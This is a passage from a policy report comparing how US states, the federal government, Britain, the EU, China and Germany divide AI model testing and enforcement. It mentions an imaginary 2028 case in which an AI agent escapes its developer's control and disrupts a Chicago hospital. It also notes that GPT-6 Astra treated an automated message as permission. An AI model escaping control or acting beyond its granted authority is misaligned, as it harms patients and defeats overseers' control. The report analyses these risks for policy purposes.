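Florida has no comparable frontier AI law, but its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sought far more drastic limits than the other three states impose. On September 28, 2026, he asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop the company from misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy.

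The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed on June 1 under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The original complaint concerned ChatGPT's effects on users, including self-harm and violence. In its September motion, Florida added the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the Hugging Face hack and attempted hacks of US government websites. It also used OpenAI's own calls for regulation against the company, arguing that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

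OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). This is a reasonable objection to the request about new models, because if only OpenAI had to stop, Floridians could soon be using a rival's model that was just as dangerous.

The judge may find it easier to grant some parts of the request than others. Courts often order companies to stop making false claims to consumers. An order about model development would cover work done mostly outside Florida, and the judge would have to define an adequate guardrail and find someone independent to check it. Florida would also normally have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting for a full trial would cause harm that money could not repair.

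Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that Florida won a procedural point in September, when a federal judge returned the case to state court after finding that "complete preemption" did not apply. That doctrine covers the few subjects on which federal law so fully replaces state law that even state-law claims belong in federal court. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

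Other states have turned to the same kind of law. On October 14, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises the main allegation: OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up safety testing. If one of these cases reaches trial, a jury might have to decide, long after the public started using a model, whether OpenAI tested it properly.

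### Why an executive order cannot cancel a state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject, or regulate it so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for the states. A state law is also preempted if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it would obstruct what Congress was trying to do.

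All of these depend on a valid federal law, and an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. President George W. Bush told state courts to give certain foreign prisoners new hearings, as an international court had required, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that his memorandum could not by itself override Texas's rules on appeals. A president who wants to displace SB 53 therefore needs a statute, or a conflicting rule from an agency that Congress has empowered to issue it.

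Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, starts with lawsuits against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those "inconsistent" with a policy of light, uniform regulation, as JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, and her memo, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, made such challenges its "sole responsibility". The order does not try to cancel state laws directly, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution or a federal statute.

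The order also threatens to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. The laws would remain in force, and a state could decide that keeping its law was worth losing the money. It could also sue, because Congress generally has to set the conditions on federal grants, and it approved the broadband money without any condition about AI laws.

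Finally, the order assigned several agencies tasks that might produce grounds for preemption. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, but the list had not appeared by late April, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to change truthful answers. Preemption on that ground would hardly affect SB 53, which requires companies to disclose information but does not dictate their models' answers.

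The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Such a standard would overlap directly with the three frontier laws, but Congress has given the FCC power mainly over communications, such as telephone and broadcasting. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the commission's attempt to stop all states from making their own net neutrality rules, because the FCC had given up the legal authority it would have needed. An FCC rule on AI testing would probably face the same objection, that the commission lacks the necessary authority.

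### What happened in Colorado

The Justice Department's first major intervention concerned a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the department joined the case on April 24. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups but exempted discrimination meant to promote diversity. The department did not mention preemption in the announcement.

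Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which it had not yet filed. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) notes that Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for the delay, because legislators were likely to change the law. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

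Legislators replaced it with a narrower law on transparency and consumer rights, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14 and which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)). The pause also covers the new law, according to LawFuel, and xAI has 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules to ask for an injunction. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, thinks the replacement may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

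The administration thus got much of what it wanted without a ruling. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the law partly to federal pressure. But Colorado was unusually easy to push, because Polis had already supported a proposal in Congress for a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The pressure had less effect on other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. Illinois passed SB 315 with support from both parties.

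The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws. Its equal protection argument would be of little use against them, since SB 53 does not require equal outcomes for different groups. The department could argue instead that forcing companies to publish risk assessments violates their freedom of speech, or that one state is regulating business across the country. The second argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*).

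### What the federal bills would displace

Congress could settle the matter with a single preemption clause, but the effect on states would depend on its wording. Suppose a new federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and did not mention audits. The table shows how three possible preemption clauses would affect existing state action.

| Clause in the federal law | California's incident reports | Illinois's audits | Florida's lawsuit |
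|---|---|---|---|
| States may go further than federal law | Continue, though developers must meet the faster federal deadline anyway | Continue | Continues |
| States may not regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models | End | End | The claims about children continue; the request about new models may fail |
| States may not enforce any law relating to AI models | End | End | Most of it probably fails |

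The federal proposals differ along these lines. The Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, would have blocked state laws for three years. If such a clause had covered audits and taken effect on January 1, 2027, Illinois would have lost the first two years of its audit programme. The Senate draft that stalled in September would also have overridden state laws. The three proposals of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws alone, so they are closest to the first row of the table.

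Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws, in a passage the company later conceded was "not precise enough". In a preemption clause, a phrase such as "relating to" can cover ordinary consumer protection law as well as laws written for AI, and companies would spend years in court arguing about its scope. A safer clause would list the state duties it replaced and expressly preserve everything else.

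### The case for one national tester

No state can match the federal government's knowledge of weapons and hacking. The NSA and the Energy Department could not share classified attack methods and nuclear secrets with fifty state offices. Each additional office with access to an unreleased model would also give thieves another place to steal it from.

Separate state tests would be wasteful too. CAISI costs about $10 million a year, so fifty state versions would cost about $500 million a year, mostly to repeat the same tests on the same few models. The states would also compete with each other and with developers for the small number of people who can do this work.

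Companies complain most about conflicting duties. Levi and colleagues warn of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three frontier laws as following a common template, which seems more accurate for now. Suppose a developer discovers a reportable incident at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027. It must report to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday and to California by March 16. It could send all three much the same report on Thursday morning. Filing three reports is a nuisance, but no developer would have to break one state's law to obey another's.

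Conflicts would arise if states began deciding which models could be released. A developer is unlikely to build a separate frontier model for each state, so the strictest state could effectively decide for the rest. Florida's request is an extreme example, because a single county judge could delay a model that hospitals in other states wanted to use to find flaws in their software. This is a good reason to make release decisions nationally, but a much weaker reason to stop states from collecting reports or suing over false claims.

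### The case for state authority

States have acted while Congress has not. Federal testing through CAISI is still voluntary, and Trump cancelled the only federal rule that made frontier developers report on their work. California, however, requires large developers to report to its Office of Emergency Services. A federal law that removed the state duties without replacing them would leave the public less protected.

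States can also try different methods before Congress commits the country to one. By 2029 the first Illinois audits should give some idea of whether auditors find anything companies missed. Legislators elsewhere can see whether reports filed within 72 hours are much less complete than those filed within 15 days.

Another advantage is independence from the White House. The officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing cannot give that order to the attorney general of Illinois. State officials have political motives too, and suing a famous company may help an attorney general win the next election. But a developer would struggle to win over the White House and every state capital at once.

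Public accountability is limited, though. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises the incidents, so voters may learn how many serious incidents happened but not which developer was responsible.

### Ways to share the work

On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they want federal oversight of safety testing and standards, led by experts and backed by consistent benchmarks. They also want a uniform government response to incidents, with public findings, and want states to keep their ability to oversee the industry. Their willingness to let the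 federal government oversee testing suggests that the two levels of government disagree less about who should test than about who may act afterwards.

An imaginary case shows how this could work. In 2028 an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down computers at a Chicago hospital, and a patient is injured. The developer reports the incident to Illinois within 72 hours, and the state passes the technical details to CAISI. Federal testers recreate the failure and check whether other companies' models behave the same way. If they do, CAISI warns all the developers, including those that have had no incident in Illinois. Meanwhile, the state attorney general investigates whether the company followed its own framework, and the patient sues for damages.

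SB 53 already allows California officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, after considering any risk to trade secrets or security. A federal tester could in turn send states an unclassified summary of what it found. States could also require developers to disclose whether a federal tester had examined each new model. This would make it more embarrassing for developers to skip a voluntary test, without revealing classified details.

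Congress would have to decide whether passing a federal test protects a developer from lawsuits. In two Supreme Court cases about medical products, the outcome depended on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient could not sue under state law over a catheter that burst, because federal regulators had approved the device and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a musician who lost part of her arm after an injection could sue the drug's maker. The same regulators had approved the drug's warning label, but the law on drugs did not bar states from adding requirements.

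The rule for drugs suits federal AI testing better than the rule for devices. It lets a developer use a good test result as evidence in its defence but still gives the developer a reason to look for dangers that the government missed. Developers would prefer the rule for devices, and they can argue that a jury with no technical training should not overrule a government laboratory. That argument would be persuasive if the laboratory had months with a finished product that never changed, but a federal AI test is much shorter, and the product may change afterwards.

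## How do other governments divide the work?

Britain's AI Security Institute has very experienced testers but no legal right to see a model. The European Union can demand access and fine a company that refuses. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. Germany decided only in June 2026 to set up a testing institute. The table shows who does each of the four jobs in these places.

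| | Writes the standard | Runs the test | Decides what follows | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Developers, with advice from the institute | AI Security Institute | Developers | Nobody |
| European Union | EU law, with a voluntary code for the details | Developers; the EU's AI Office can run its own tests | Developers at first; the European Commission can step in later | European Commission |
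| China | Cyberspace Administration of China and a national standards committee | Companies or assessors they hire; officials can check | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
| Germany | EU law | The new institute, once it is ready | Developers, then the European Commission | European Commission |

### Britain's testers

The British institute belonged to the science ministry, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. The institute is still a civilian body but now works much closer to the prime minister.

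By March 2026 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models, and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, puts its funding at £66 million a year. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $86 million, more than eight times CAISI's budget. This comparison exaggerates the difference in spending between the two governments, because the NSA and the Energy Department pay for their own testing. Still, the British institute can pay more than the rest of the civil service and has priority access to computing power, and both help it keep up with developers.

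Britain's intelligence agencies help the AI Security Institute but do not run it. According to the institute, Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency. The UK government also lists the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, among the bodies it coordinates with on AI risks. This arrangement resembles the American hybrid of 2024.

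The institute had a new director, Henry de Zoete, by September. That month its former chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These close links should help urgent findings reach the prime minister quickly, but they could also make it easier for politicians to discourage awkward reports. So far the institute has published awkward material, including its study of GPT-6 Astra and an account of its own mistakes in the July testing incident.

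The institute has no power to act on what it finds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so the institute may not see new models before release or hear about incidents. If it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe, the company does not have to act.

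In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help developers work out good practices that could later inform formal standards. It adds that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials legal powers that Britain's testers lack. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

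The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these duties. It can start by asking for documents. If they do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through a software interface and ask for the source code. Depending on the results, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market.

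A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $900 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The developers' duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them started a year later. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before fining it, so as of early December 2026 it has had little time to complete a case. It is too early to say how readily the Commission will use its strongest powers.

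The EU's AI Act lets developers release models without prior approval. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the EU's code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. No comparable law backs the White House Accord.

Even with legal access, the Office needs experts who know what to request to test a model well. A developer could hand over exactly what the Commission asked for and not mention weaknesses its own staff had noticed.

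### How China approves chatbots

China comes closest to licensing, with a system led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots.

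The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone, and a 2024 technical standard describes how. The assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. Provincial officials review the company's filing and can test the service before the filing goes to the national regulator.

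Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that China's system began as light registration after release and became a licence when officials started to withhold approval. He wants the United States to avoid any compulsory review before release, in case it develops the same way. His account understates how much Beijing wanted to control speech from the beginning. The 2023 rules already required AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But he is right that a registration duty can work as a licence if officials can delay accepting the form, and that could happen in a country with very different politics.

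China's strict approval process has not made its models safe in the sense American and British testers usually mean. The 2024 standard mostly covers what a chatbot says, including political content and discrimination. Z.ai was able to publish the weights of GLM-5.2, a model that CAISI found would help users write cyberattacks. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they would not apply to a dangerous model used only internally.

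### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026, to create an AI Security Institute. The AI Act already applies to Germany, but the Institute for Law & AI explains that each member state remains responsible for its own national security, while the AI Office looks at risks to the EU as a whole. For example, if a model could break into software that only German hospitals use, the German government would urgently want to know, even if the danger was too local to count as systemic under the Act.

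For now the institute is not a separate organisation. A core group had started work by early August, drawing on the Federal Office for Information Security for security questions and the Federal Network Agency for safety questions. The government has not decided the institute's legal form, its location or how far its work will extend beyond hacking. Most outside proposals would give it between €60 million and €75 million a year, similar to the British budget.

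German public-sector pay is far below what AI specialists can earn elsewhere. The Institute for Law & AI suggests making the new body a limited company owned by the federal government. Such a company could pay more and move money between projects as risks change. Germany already has a state-owned company of this type to fund high-risk inventions. The new company would still need a law exempting it from the usual limits on pay.

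Developers may also be nervous about the two parent agencies, because both have enforcement powers. The Federal Network Agency, which helps enforce the AI Act in Germany, could in theory ask the Commission for enforcement action based on something a company had told the new body in confidence. The Institute for Law & AI therefore suggests that the new body share only general findings with the two agencies, without information about particular developers.

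This rule would probably help the institute get access to unreleased models. It would be a bad rule in an emergency, though, because testers who found that one company's model could shut down a power grid would have to keep the company's name from the agencies best placed to respond. An exception for imminent danger, written in advance so that developers knew about it, would solve most of the problem.

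### What governments test together

Britain has encouraged other countries to build institutes like its own. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts such institutes in 10 other countries, including France and Japan. Many of them belong to an international network that started in 2024. The network has no authority over its members or over companies. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

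Joint tests let the members compare methods. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute reported on an international exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The aim was to improve agent testing rather than to approve any particular agent.

Fewer countries have tested unreleased models together. The British and American institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, and in July 2026 they tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Britain's newer partnerships seem to involve less access to models. According to the AI Security Institute, Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia covers best practice and research findings. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement the following month.

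Sharing software is easier than sharing secret models. Several other national institutes use Inspect, Britain's free testing program, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere. A small institute can start with Inspect instead of writing its own software, and another country can rerun the same test to check a surprising result. But a flaw in a shared tool or practice, such as the automated message that GPT-6 Astra treated as permission, can mislead everyone who uses it at once.

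### When the White House asked developers to wait

Britain could easily lose its early access. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it.

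A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim, but Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies, and its testers had found flaws in American models, which helped the developers fix them. Asking the British testers to wait also meant that fewer experts would examine each model before release.

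The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had dropped the request within weeks. Reuters could not immediately get confirmation from the White House or the companies, according to its story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer.

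It is unclear whether the request was based on the unpublished August framework. The official said that having the US review models first was "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests a general rule. But Executive Order 14409, which led to the framework, does not forbid developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner still listed this as an open question on October 13, two days after the Telegraph's report. The administration may therefore have given up a written rule, made an exception for Britain, or withdrawn a request that was never in the framework.

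Even a rule that only made Britain wait until US testing ended could leave it very little time to test a model before release. Suppose the US government tests a model for 30 days, the developer then gives it to trusted partners, and the public gets it six weeks later. British testers who started alongside the partners would have 42 days before the public release. They would have none if the developer skipped the partner stage and released the model publicly as soon as the American tests ended.

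The White House can also issue export orders, which are stronger than requests. The June order covered every foreign national, so, read literally, it would have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting British officials test Fable or Mythos 5. A British institute would struggle to challenge such an order in an American court.

### Would legal powers help Britain?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and the lack of any power to restrict or halt their use. The government has not committed to a law. In a September letter to the committee's chair, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

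A British law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. The law would work best on a company that wanted British customers and objected to the test only because it was inconvenient. But if the US government had told an American company not to share its model, the company would have to choose which government to obey. It would probably choose the US, which could prosecute its executives at home, and could then launch late in Britain or not at all. The EU faces the same difficulty, although its much larger market gives developers more reason to comply.

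Keeping a model off the local market also protects a country only partly. An AI agent running on a server in Virginia can attack a hospital in Manchester even if no one in Britain can buy the model. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. It is seeking evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. A convention could help if it gave allied testers a right of access that no single government could suspend, but the United States would have to agree to it.

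Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute rely less on early access. It could, for example, help British companies that audit AI or study ways to trace what AI agents do. This work would keep the institute useful during another dispute with Washington, but it would not replace early testing. Without early testing, British officials would learn what a dangerous model could do at about the same time as attackers.

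The United States is in a much better position to use legal powers, since it is home to most of the leading Western developers and could require access to their models without keeping any off the market. Britain's experience could also reassure any American officials who worry that developers will stop cooperating with a government tester that publishes criticism. In September the British institute published an unflattering study of GPT-6 Astra, and it later tested OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is good evidence that a tester with no legal powers can criticise a company publicly and still be allowed to test its later models, although one case cannot prove that every developer would be as tolerant.
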